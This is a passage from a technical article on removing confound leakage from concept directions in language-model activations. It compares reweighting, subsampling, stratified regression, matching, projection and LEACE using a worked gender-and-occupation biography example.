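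The weights also balance properties that differ between the groups only because of occupation. If nurses' biographies mention hospitals more often, whether the nurses are women or men, the two weighted groups will still mention hospitals at the same rate. Copying the rare examples has the same effect as weighting them, and sampling them more often has the same effect in expectation (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025).

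### Effective sample size and empty groups

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends more on fewer people. The effective sample size measures this loss. Mackay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Score Weighting to Ensure Balance in Key Subgroups or Strata*, a guide for medical researchers, give the formula

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The formula assumes that the noise has the same variance in every group. For the biographies, it gives 1,000² / (900 × 0.31 + 100 × 25) = 360, so the weighted estimate is as precise as one from 360 people spread evenly over the four groups.

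A general formula follows for any sample with this symmetry. Let p be the share of each gender in its majority occupation. The weights are 1/(2p) for the majority groups and 1/(2(1−p)) for the minority groups. The sum of the squared weights is n/(4p(1−p)), so the effective sample size is

4p(1−p)·n.

Subsampling keeps (1−p)n/2 people from each group, or 2(1−p)n in total. In the biographies, that is 50 people per group and 200 altogether. For 1,000 people, the two methods compare as follows:

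| Share in majority occupation | Weights | Effective size with weights | Size after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.71 and 1.67 | 840 | 600 |
| 90% | 0.56 and 5 | 360 | 200 |
| 99% | 0.51 and 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 100% | 0.5 and undefined | – | 0 |

At 99%, ten people carry half of the total weight. At 100%, there are no female engineers or male nurses to weight, so the remaining people all have the same weight and the estimate stays at *a* + *b*. Mackay and colleagues use the term "positivity" for the requirement that no group be empty. A researcher with empty groups has to create the missing texts, for example by editing.

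Weighting is at most twice as precise as subsampling, because the ratio of the two sizes is 2p. A researcher who subsamples can recover the lost precision by repeating the random draw many times and averaging the directions. As the number of draws grows, this average approaches the weighted difference of means.

The same formula works without the symmetry if the researcher applies it to each class separately. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the group sizes in CelebA's training set. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond examples are men, compared with about half of the other 138,503. A difference of means for blond hair therefore contains −0.43 times the direction for "male". Weighting removes this term but reduces the effective number of blond examples to about 7,100.

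### When a noisier estimate is worth it

With only 1,000 biographies, removing the leakage can move the estimate further from *a*. The table gives each estimate's approximate cosine with *a*, using the earlier noise variance of 0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The second row uses the square roots of the weights, a common compromise.

| Method | Units of *b* per unit of *a* | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
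|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Square-root weights | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Full weights | 0 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Subsampling | 0 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Full weights give a higher cosine than no weights only above about 4,600 people, but the cosine counts errors in all directions equally. Without weights, the estimate contains 0.8 units of occupation in every sample. With full weights and 1,000 people, the occupation component is random and typically about 0.03, and the rest of the error is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions. If the goal is to steer gender without steering occupation, the weighted estimate is better even with 1,000 people. But if the noise is concentrated in a few dimensions that affect the output, the extra variance from weighting could seriously degrade the steering.

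### Why weights can fail with a logistic probe

In logistic regression, an example with weight w has a loss of w·log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the probe's score for the example, taken as positive if the example is on the correct side. When the margin is large, the loss is close to w·exp(−m), which equals exp(−(m − ln w)), so the weight has about the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. In the biographies, the rare groups have nine times the weight of the common ones, which shifts their margins by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 relative to the common groups.

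If some plane separates the two classes perfectly, an unregularised probe can always reduce its loss by making its weight vector longer. The margins then grow without limit, and a shift of 2.2 becomes negligible. The examples closest to the boundary determine the final direction, however heavily each is weighted in the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction when the classes are linearly separable. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that weighted logistic regression with a vanishing penalty has the same limit for any weights between two positive constants. Subsampling still works because it gives some examples a weight of zero, which removes them from the data.

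Activations are usually separable. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) notes that a plane can always separate the classes if the examples' vectors are linearly independent. This is nearly always true when there are more dimensions than examples. With 4,096 dimensions, a plane can separate 1,000 biographies under any labeling, even a random one.

In the running example, the maximum-margin direction has about 0.66 units of occupation per unit of gender, with or without weights. That is only slightly less than the 0.8 in the unweighted difference of means.

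The weights do matter early in training. If a probe starts from zero, its first gradient step points along the weighted difference of means, which has no occupation component. Further training moves the probe towards the maximum-margin direction, but slowly, because the margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Soudry and colleagues showed. Stopping early keeps the probe near that first direction, and a strong penalty on large weights has a similar effect. But a researcher who regularises that strongly could compute the weighted difference of means directly.

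### How the problem came to light

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. An L2 penalty restored part of it, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class did change the result. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences, but this took over 100 passes, and fine-tuning usually uses three or four.

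*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained formally why the effect fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison on small artificial data sets. The weights affected logistic regression only when no line could separate the classes.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses the early phase of training in a simplified network. Without loss weights, the network learns to distinguish the common classes first and the rare ones last. With suitable weights, it learns all the distinctions at about the same speed, though both versions end at the same solution. The network learns its own representation, so the result explains why early stopping helps in general but does not show when to stop training a probe on fixed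 activations.

The experiment closest to a concept probe is in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird. They fitted unregularised logistic regression with group weights to random features computed from a frozen image network. The error in the worst group was 26.6% with 90 features and at least 42.4% with enough features to fit every training picture.

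They argue that a classifier with many dimensions can use the background to classify most pictures and memorise the few exceptions through noise. If this takes smaller weights than using the bird itself, the maximum-margin solution relies on the background. Subsampling makes the exceptions as common as the other pictures, so relying on the background no longer takes smaller weights. After they subsampled to 4.6% of the training pictures, adding features lowered the worst-group error.

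Idrissi and colleagues then compared the two methods on four benchmarks. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and its confound is negation. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and its confound is mentions of identity. The table shows percent accuracy in the worst group.

| Data set | Examples in smallest group | No balancing | Group reweighting | Group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
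| CelebA | 1,387 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| CivilComments | 12,731 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

Reweighting and subsampling performed about equally well when the researchers could tune regularisation and stop training early. When they considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, the average for subsampling fell by 1.5 points, while the average for reweighting fell by 12 points, to below that of the tuned models without balancing. Subsampling was also more than six times as fast per pass through the data.

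Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying subsampling first. This is sensible for training a network or an unregularised probe, but not for a difference of means, where weighting always works and is more precise.

### More examples than dimensions

Weights start to affect an unregularised probe when there are enough examples that no plane separates the classes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that the usual weights are then too small. They studied a linear classifier with squared loss and classes of unequal size. Let δ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, and π the share of the smaller class. To equalise the errors of the two classes, the ratio of the weights must be

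(2(1−π) − δ) / (2π − δ).

For very large samples, δ is near zero and the ratio is the usual (1−π)/π. When π and δ are both 0.2, it is 7 instead of 4. The correction is necessary because the classifier partly fits each heavily weighted example through its noise, which reduces that example's influence on the rest of the solution. With the corrected ratio, weighting gave lower errors than subsampling.

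The same algebra applies to leakage, with the small groups in place of the smaller class. In the biographies, π is 0.1, so δ must be below 0.2, which means more than 20,480 biographies for 4,096 dimensions. With 40,960 biographies, the rare groups need 17 times the weight of the common ones instead of nine times. With fewer than 20,480, no finite weights remove all the leakage from this kind of probe.

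Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, is a partial remedy that needs no group labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that without whitening, a maximum-margin probe favours directions with large variance, which often represent confounds. For the biographies, their formula for the whitened probe gives 0.42 units of occupation per unit of gender, the same leakage as in linear discriminant analysis, compared with 0.66 before whitening.

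### Choosing which groups to balance

Balancing the wrong groups can be worse than doing nothing. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this on four data sets in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. In the chest X-ray data, the target was fluid around the lungs, the confound was a pacemaker, and the third attribute was the patient's sex. The pacemaker predicted the fluid in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. Without balancing, classifiers relied on the confound, and in several of the data sets their accuracy differed between groups defined by the third attribute.

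Balancing by the third attribute alone, as a researcher might do after seeing such a gap between the sexes, reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments across the data sets and methods and made no difference in four. For a difference of means, this is because weights that equalise the sexes lower the effective sample size but leave the correlation between pacemakers and fluid in place. Balancing the combinations of target and confound generally helped.

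Balancing target and confound can also make another imbalance worse. Suppose that 60% of the female engineers' biographies mention children, compared with 20% in each of the other groups. In the original data, 24% of the women's biographies and 20% of the men's mention children, so the estimate contains 0.04 times the direction for children. After weighting, the 50 female engineers carry half of the women's total weight, so the women's share rises to 40% and the estimate contains 0.2 times that direction. Anything else unusual about those 50 biographies is amplified too.

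This risk is serious because whatever makes a group rare often makes its members unusual in other ways too. A website that mostly profiles male engineers may include women only in a series on working mothers. If the researcher also has labels for children, balancing all eight combinations solves the problem, but some of those groups will be very small. Without those labels, the best safeguard is to read the 100 heavily weighted biographies.

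### What balancing does to accuracy

Removing a confound that helps prediction makes the direction less accurate overall at classifying texts. In the biographies, replacing the unweighted discriminant with the clean direction *a* lowers the error in the rare groups from 20% to 5.7% but raises the overall error from 3.7% to 5.7%.

Reweighting can also harm the smaller group. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a medical condition that affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority, then weighted the data to make the condition independent of group membership. With weighting, logistic regression missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Their classifier used group membership as an input and the difference in prevalence was real, so weighting removed valid information. Removing that information is the purpose when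 estimating a concept direction, but a researcher who then uses the direction as a detector should check the errors in each group.

### The cost of labels and of mistakes in them

Weighting needs a label for the confound on every example. Labeling the occupation in 1,000 biographies would cost $150 at the $0.15 Kaushik and colleagues paid per check, compared with $650 for rewriting them. Errors in these labels have a disproportionate effect. If 5% of the occupation labels are wrong at random, an average of 70 women have the label "engineer", but 22.5 of them are really nurses. After weighting, the estimate still contains 0.32*b*, or 0.49*b* if 10% of the labels are wrong.

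Alloula and colleagues found classifiers fairly robust to such mistakes. Performance fell once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but remained higher than without balancing. This is consistent with the calculation, since a direction with 0.49*b* is still much better than one with 0.8*b*, though far from clean.

Most of the leakage comes from people in the large groups who are mislabeled as belonging to the small ones. The researcher can therefore recheck only the 140 people labeled as belonging to the small groups, which costs another $21. If the second check is perfect, the leakage falls from 0.32 to less than 0.01. Random mistakes in the gender labels are less harmful, because they shorten the estimate without adding occupation to it.

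Several methods try to avoid labeling every example. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) infers which examples belong to the rare groups and uses those guesses to rebalance the data. In a single run on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many examples as the rare groups contained. Flagging too many examples may be acceptable when training a classifier, but in the biographies, flagging all 100 people in the rare groups and 100 others would leave 0.5*b* in the estimate.

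*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small validation set with correct group labels. The method combines the groups in this set in chosen proportions, giving more weight to the rare ones. Within each class, it then computes the minimum total distance that the training examples' features must move to match this reference set. An example gets a low weight if giving it more weight would increase that distance. Mislabeled examples tend to lie far from the reference examples of their labeled class, so they also get low weights. The method achieved the best worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, including when the wrong labels were concentrated in the rare groups.

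Unlike group weights, these weights depend on the activations themselves. This is a drawback when estimating a concept direction, because the weights can also favour examples that resemble the validation set in other ways. A researcher who has such a validation set can compute a group-balanced difference of means from it alone and compare the two directions.

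## Estimating the direction with the confound held constant

Two nurses have the same occupation, so occupation adds nothing to the difference between their activations. A researcher with occupation labels can therefore keep all 1,000 biographies, compare women only with men who have the same job, and combine the comparisons. Statisticians have long estimated treatment effects this way, by averaging differences within strata, fitting a regression or matching individuals. For a concept direction, the treatment is the target concept and the outcome is the activation.

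### Differences within each stratum

Among the nurses, the women's mean activation is *a* + *b* and the men's is *b*, so the difference is *a*. Among the engineers, the means are *a* and zero, and the difference is again *a*. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, write the combined estimate as

Σ P(z)·d(z),

where d(z) is the difference of means in stratum z and P(z) is that stratum's share of the data. Both shares are 0.5 here, and the result is *a*.

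The group-weighted difference of means is exactly the same vector as the average of the per-stratum differences d(z), with the same precision, because each weighted mean already averages over strata in the proportions P(z). Computing each d(z) separately lets the researcher check whether the gender direction depends on occupation before averaging.

If a concept varies in strength, a researcher can also hold its presence constant. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) estimates a direction in image networks from the covariance between the activations and the concept's strength, using only image patches that contain the concept. Including patches without it biases the estimate when the data contain several concepts.

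### Regression on target and confound together

A regression models each of the 4,096 entries of the activation as a constant plus one coefficient times gender plus another times occupation. The 4,096 gender coefficients form the estimated direction, which is *a* in the running example.

We can compute the same estimate as the regression in two steps, which show how it combines the strata. First, we subtract the share of women in each person's occupation from that person's gender label. This leaves a residual of 0.1 for a female nurse (1 − 0.9), −0.9 for a male nurse, 0.9 for a female engineer and −0.1 for a male engineer. Then we multiply each person's activation by their residual, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared residuals.

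The 450 female nurses have a total weight of 45 and the 50 male nurses a total of −45, so the nurses contribute 45 times their difference of means. The engineers also contribute 45 times theirs. The squared residuals add up to 90, so the regression gives each stratum half the weight. In general, a stratum of n people with a share p of women contributes n·p(1−p) times its difference, and

regression direction = Σ n·p(1−p)·d(z) / Σ n·p(1−p).

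The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the gender label within the stratum, so regression weights each stratum by its size times the variance of the target within it. Hazlett and Shinkre credit this result to a 1998 paper by Angrist. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) states the rule in a form that also covers targets with more than two values.

Subtracting each stratum's mean activation from its members' activations and then taking an ordinary difference of means gives a shorter vector in the same direction. A researcher can also train a probe on the centred activations. Occupation no longer varies in them, so the probe's direction can't tilt toward or away from occupation.

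Regression is most useful when there are several confounds. Seven two-valued confounds make 128 strata with about eight biographies each, and many strata would contain only women or only men. A regression needs just nine coefficients per entry, but it assumes that the effects of the confounds are additive.

### Matching

A third option is to match each woman with a man in the same occupation and average the differences. If each man can appear in only one pair, this is the same as subsampling, with 50 pairs of nurses and 50 of engineers. If men can appear in several pairs, every woman gets a match, but nurses then make up 90% of the pairs. Matching each man with a woman as well, and pooling both sets of pairs, gives the two occupations equal weight again.

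Matching can be done without confound labels. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in the negative texts. An activation represents both the token and its context, so subtracting a similar one should leave mainly the difference in context. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences to split a steering vector into components. In a vector for unsafe responses, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

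Matching on activations would barely control for occupation in the running example. Noise gives the squared distances from one woman's biography to the men's a standard deviation of about 16, while a difference in occupation adds only 1. The man's biography nearest to a female nurse's would therefore usually be an engineer's. The method can hold a confound constant only if the confound accounts for much of the distance between activations.

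### When the estimates differ

If the gender direction is the same in every occupation, all three methods recover it. If it varies, the result depends on how much weight each method gives each stratum. A different sample might have 500 nurses, 90% of them women, and 500 engineers, 50% of them women, with typicality again making the difference *a* + *u* for nurses and *a* − *u* for engineers.

| Method | Weight on nurses | Estimate | Cosine with *a* | Effective sample size |
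|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over strata | 0.50 | *a* | 1 | 529 |
| Regression | 0.26 | *a* − 0.47*u* | 0.90 | 680 |
| Matching each woman to all men in her occupation | 0.64 | *a* + 0.29*u* | 0.96 | 392 |

Regression gives the engineers nearly three times the weight of the nurses because the comparison of women with men is more precise when both are common. This weighting makes regression the best choice if the direction does not vary between occupations, as the last column shows.

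Hazlett and Shinkre argue that the unequal weights result from a misspecified model, because the regression assumes the same difference in every stratum. They recommend adding the product of target and confound to the regression. The researcher should first subtract the confound's mean, because otherwise the gender coefficient applies only to the engineers (z = 0). The regression then gives *a*, the average over strata, but loses its advantage in precision.

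### Holding a consequence of the target constant

Some properties that correlate with the target should be allowed to vary. People usually choose a child's first name according to gender, so names are a consequence of gender and help a reader recognise it. Earlier, the gender direction was *a* = 0.8*p* + 0.6*q*, with *p* for pronouns and *q* for names. Comparing women and men with the same kind of name, such as a female and a male Taylor, removes the contribution of names and leaves an estimate of 0.8*p*. This has a cosine of 0.8 with *a*, the same as for edits that change only the pronouns.

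Removing a consequence of a concept causes a loss only when that consequence is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Occupation is partly a consequence of gender, since gender influences which jobs people take, but removing it does no harm here because the researcher has decided that occupation is not part of the gender concept.

Another problem arises when a consequence has more than one cause. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied how models represent jealousy. Their test stories vary whether another person outdoes the protagonist (superiority) and whether the activity matters to the protagonist (relevance). They set jealousy to 5 if both are present, 2 if only superiority is present, and 1 otherwise.

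They did not hold jealousy constant, and under their rule a researcher could not estimate the superiority direction that way. Stories with a jealousy of 1 never contain a superior rival and stories with a jealousy of 2 or 5 always do, so no jealousy level has both kinds of story to compare.

A coarser label that counts only a 5 as jealous gives a misleading answer. Among the stories without jealousy, all those with a superior rival are about activities that do not matter. If the four combinations are equally common, half of those without a superior rival are about activities that matter. The difference between these two groups is therefore *s* − 0.5*r*, where *s* and *r* are the directions for superiority and relevance. The two properties were uncorrelated in the full set, but holding jealousy constant made them correlated because jealousy depends on both.

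### Projecting the confound's direction out afterwards

The projection method first estimates the target's direction from the unbalanced data and the confound's direction separately, then subtracts from the first its component along the second. For example, suppose the target's true direction is *a*, the confound's direction is *b*, and the estimate from the unbalanced data is *a* + 0.8*b*. If *a* and *b* are orthogonal, removing the component along *b* leaves *a*.

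Now let *a* and *b* be unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Holding occupation constant still gives *a*, because the estimate depends only on differences between people with the same job. Projection gives *a* − 0.5*b*, regardless of the initial leakage. This vector has a cosine of 0.87 with *a*, because projection removes the component of *a* along *b*, which is part of the gender direction.

| Cosine between *a* and *b* | Cosine with *a*, no correction | Cosine with *a*, *b* projected out |
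|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

At a cosine of 0.5, projection is slightly worse than no correction by this measure. The uncorrected vector leans towards nursing, and projection overcorrects so that it leans away. Steering a male engineer's activation along *a* − 0.5*b* changes the gender but also moves the activation half a unit further from the nurses.

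The projected vector works well as a detector. Its dot product with *b* is zero, so its score for a biography does not depend on occupation. The vector to use for detecting a concept can therefore differ from the one to add when steering.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, separate the two roles by changing coordinates. Each trait gets its own coordinate, and increasing it by one unit adds the trait's original steering vector without changing the other coordinates. This method doesn't delete what the traits share, which matters for pairs such as coordination and power, whose vectors had a correlation of 0.87.

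They tested the method on sycophancy and warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered its score from 85.0 to 46.0, but warmth also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time raised warmth to only 30.0 with ordinary vectors, compared with 42.0 or 43.0 in the new coordinates. The sycophancy score was 51.5 in all three cases. The method does not change the vectors, so any leakage in them remains, and the gain probably comes from how far it moves each coordinate.

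Projection also requires a clean direction for the confound. An ordinary difference of means between nurses and engineers gives *b* + 0.8*a*, because most of the nurses are women. If *a* and *b* are orthogonal, projecting this vector out of *a* + 0.8*b* leaves a multiple of *a* − 0.8*b*. Its cosine with *a* is still 0.78, and only the sign of the leakage has changed. The researcher could avoid this by estimating the occupation direction within each gender, but could also use the labels needed for that to estimate *a* directly.

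Shou and Guan used projection to separate superiority from relevance. For each factor, they averaged the differences over up to 200 pairs of short stories and projected out the directions of the other factors. One factor, the day of the week, was a placebo. The stories in each pair had to share their domain, relationship and sentence structure, so there should have been little leakage for projection to remove. The overlap between the superiority and relevance vectors may therefore reflect meaning that the two concepts share, and projection would delete that meaning.

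### Making several directions orthogonal together

Erogullari and colleagues adjust all directions at once instead of subtracting one from another. Their loss for the 40 attributes in CelebA combines the error in reconstructing the activations from the labels and directions with a weighted penalty on the squared cosine between every pair of directions. The researcher can raise the penalty for particular pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

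In the running example, the joint adjustment recovers *a* and *b* exactly. They are the closest pair of orthogonal directions to the estimates *a* + 0.8*b* and *b* + 0.8*a*, because each estimate contains the same amount of the other concept. If occupation moved the activation twice as far as gender, the adjusted gender direction would have a cosine of 0.95 with *a*, compared with 0.53 without the adjustment. If instead the true directions had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the adjusted gender direction would have a cosine of 0.97 with *a*.

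On CelebA, the directions became almost completely orthogonal within 300 passes through the data. The average AUROC for detecting the attributes ended slightly lower, rising most for "pale skin" and falling most for "young". A small penalty weight raised average AUROC slightly, but a very large one lowered it sharply, because random orthogonal directions also satisfy the penalty.

Steering an image generator towards "necktie" with the adjusted direction added the necktie and little else, whereas the original direction also added moustaches. Erogullari and colleagues showed this on only a few pictures, but they also ran a controlled test. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it. A white box appeared in half of the pictures with a timestamp and in 10% of those without.

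Removing the original timestamp direction from the classifier's activations improved accuracy only slightly on pictures with a timestamp and reduced it on clean pictures. Removing the adjusted direction gave good accuracy on both. Orthogonal directions suit the timestamp and the box because the two are unrelated. But the penalty also pushes the directions for CelebA's "no beard" and "goatee" labels towards orthogonality, even though those labels are mutually exclusive.

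### How LEACE differs from orthogonal projection

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a closed-form method for removing a concept from activations. It proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if all of the concept's classes have the same mean activation. Many linear edits make these means equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction that correlates with the concept, and reverses the rescaling.

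Orthogonal projection uses the same vector to measure how much of a concept an activation contains and to subtract it. For a concept with two values, LEACE measures with the weights of a linear discriminant and subtracts along the difference of means. Using LEACE to erase occupation from the 1,000 biographies and then computing the gender difference gives a multiple of *a* − 0.42*b*. Its cosine with *a* is 0.92, compared with 0.78 for orthogonal projection of the same data.

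The paper tested LEACE by removing gender from BERT's representations of real biographies. Afterwards, a classifier could predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE removes only linear information, so a nonlinear classifier might still recover gender.

A successor to LEACE is less suitable for estimating a direction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the condition that the covariance between the activations and a chosen label must not change. This protects useful information when erasing a concept, but if the chosen label is gender, the difference of means stays at *a* + 0.8*b*, with all of its leakage.

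### Using other concepts instead of confound labels

Contrastive covariance steering, the method of Xenos and colleagues, needs labels for a set of concepts but not for the confound. It first computes the target concept's displacement, which is its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. For each concept, it then computes the scatter, a matrix of how far the examples lie from that common average in each direction. It subtracts r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter, where r sets how strongly to suppress what the other concepts share. Finally, it keeps the k directions in which the result is largest and projects the displacement onto them.

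Xenos and colleagues tested the correction with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They grouped the examples into five topics and built two sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. In the skewed set, the uncorrected displacement had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 for the corrected vector.

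| Data and method | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Natural mix, no correction | 0.565 |
| Skewed, no correction | 0.306 |
| Skewed, known topic direction projected out | 0.583 |
| Skewed, contrastive covariance steering | 0.543 |

The score combines how strongly the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The method recovered most of the score lost to the skew without using topic labels. Projecting out the known topic direction scored slightly higher than the uncorrected vector from the natural mix, perhaps because that mix was not perfectly balanced either.

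The method assumes that the other classes vary along the confound. Take five classes of equal size, with *a* now the target's direction and *b* an orthogonal topic direction. Suppose 90% of the target's examples and half of the others are about the topic. The uncorrected vector has 0.4 units of topic per unit of the target. Keeping only the top direction (k = 1) reduces this to 0.32 with r = 1 and to 0.04 with r = 10. If none of the other classes contained the topic, the uncorrected vector would have 0.9 units, and the correction with r = 1 would raise this to 0.98, treating the topic as part of the concept.

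It also works best with several other classes. With only two classes, such as women and men, the class means lie equally far from their average on opposite sides. At r = 1, subtracting one scatter from the other cancels these displacements, so the result depends only on how the variation within the two classes differs. The method's good results on the truthful and untruthful statements of TruthfulQA suggest that this difference can be enough. On AxBench, adding five to ten other concepts clearly improved the scores. They peaked at 20 concepts and declined at 50, possibly because a larger pool includes concepts related to the target, and the method then suppresses the features they share with it.

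### Gaps in the correction and its cost

As with crossed data, holding occupation constant does not control for confounds that nobody recorded, such as whether a biography mentions children. Errors in the occupation labels leave the same leakage as with group weights.

A recorded confound can also bias the estimate if its effect is not linear. Suppose the researcher includes text length in the regression as a number, but the model has a separate direction for medium-length texts. If 20% of the women's biographies and 60% of the men's are of medium length, and the rest are evenly split between short and long, the average length can be the same for both. In that case the regression makes no adjustment for length, and the estimate contains −0.4 times the medium-length direction. Treating short, medium and long texts as three strata removes this error.

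Strata without overlap are easy to miss. If the researcher adds 200 midwives, all women, the within-stratum difference for midwives is undefined. A regression with a coefficient for each occupation still runs, but it gives the midwives zero weight because their gender does not vary, as *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024) points out. The resulting direction describes only nurses and engineers. A regression that treats the confound as a number can instead extrapolate to strata where one gender is missing. Hazlett and Shinkre warn that some examples may then get negative weights, although positive weights do not guarantee sound comparisons.

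Once the labels exist, these estimates require no more texts and very little computation. For one confound, the regression inverts a single three-by-three matrix and uses it for all 4,096 entries. A researcher can easily compute both the average over strata and the regression estimate and compare them. If the two vectors differ by more than sampling noise, the gender direction varies between occupations, and the researcher has to decide which occupations the direction should represent.

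## Testing whether the direction is clean

Researchers often judge a concept direction by its accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but aren't used to estimate the direction. This check cannot detect a confound, because the held-out examples contain the same correlation. In the biographies, choosing the more accurate direction would mean choosing the one with leakage. The uncorrected difference of means, *a* + 0.8*b*, correctly classifies the gender of 94.8% of new people, compared with 94.3% for the exact gender direction, *a*.

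### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke tested how accurate a probe can be when trained without any example of its concept. They used 148 visual concepts, such as "horse" and "building", in the image classifier ResNet50. For each concept, they first trained a probe on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 of its false positives, pictures without the concept that the probe had classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without the concept.

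The second kind of probe detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, even though its training data contained no pictures of the concept. Ordinary probes averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%. The directions from the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

The three researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, but choosing false positives this way would make the two directions similar even without a confound. Suppose a probe for the biographies uses the clean direction *a*. Its false positives are men whose activations happen to lie unusually far along *a*, so a second probe trained to separate them from other men would find *a* again.

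Their test with new backgrounds is stronger evidence. They replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture without the concept. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for ordinary probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means. The pasted pictures look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. But probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, so most of the drop for ordinary probes probably happened because they had relied on the background.

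### Predicting the confound from the direction

A more informative test is to project each text onto the direction and check whether the score predicts the confound. The researcher has to do this separately for women and men. Most of the nurses are women, so in the full sample even the clean direction *a* predicts occupation with 85% accuracy.

Among women, the score along *a* does not predict occupation (AUROC 0.5). The score along *a* + 0.8*b* ranks a random nurse above a random engineer 92% of the time, and the discriminant, which has about half as much leakage, does so 81% of the time. The test needs occupation labels and some female engineers, but no new texts.

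The result is harder to interpret if the two concepts' directions overlap. If *a* and *b* have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the clean direction *a* has an AUROC of 0.87 for occupation among women, while the projected vector *a* − 0.5*b* has an AUROC of 0.5. The test can therefore identify a clean detector, but not necessarily a clean direction for steering.

A researcher who has a clean direction for the confound can also test the estimate by computing the cosine between the two directions, as Xenos and colleagues did with skewed topics.

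### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) extend the prediction test to four measures. These measures apply to a subspace, which is usually a single direction for a two-valued concept. The researcher splits each activation into the parts inside and outside the subspace, then trains classifiers on each part.

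| Measure | What the classifier predicts | From which part | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Target, accuracy | Inside | As high as with the full activation |
| Leakage | Target, accuracy | Outside | No better than guessing the commonest class |
| Purity | Other concept, error rate | Inside | No better than guessing the commonest class |
| Interference | Other concept, error rate | Outside | As low as with the full activation |

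In their terminology, "leakage" means target information left outside the subspace. A confound that has entered the estimated direction would instead lower purity.

They applied the measures to gender and profession in BERT, using short biographies of people in 28 professions. To test whether the results generalise, they used one set of biographies to estimate the subspaces, a second to train the classifiers and a third to score them. The table gives their results for gender, in percent. They also tested the covariance between activations and labels, which for two classes points along the difference of means.

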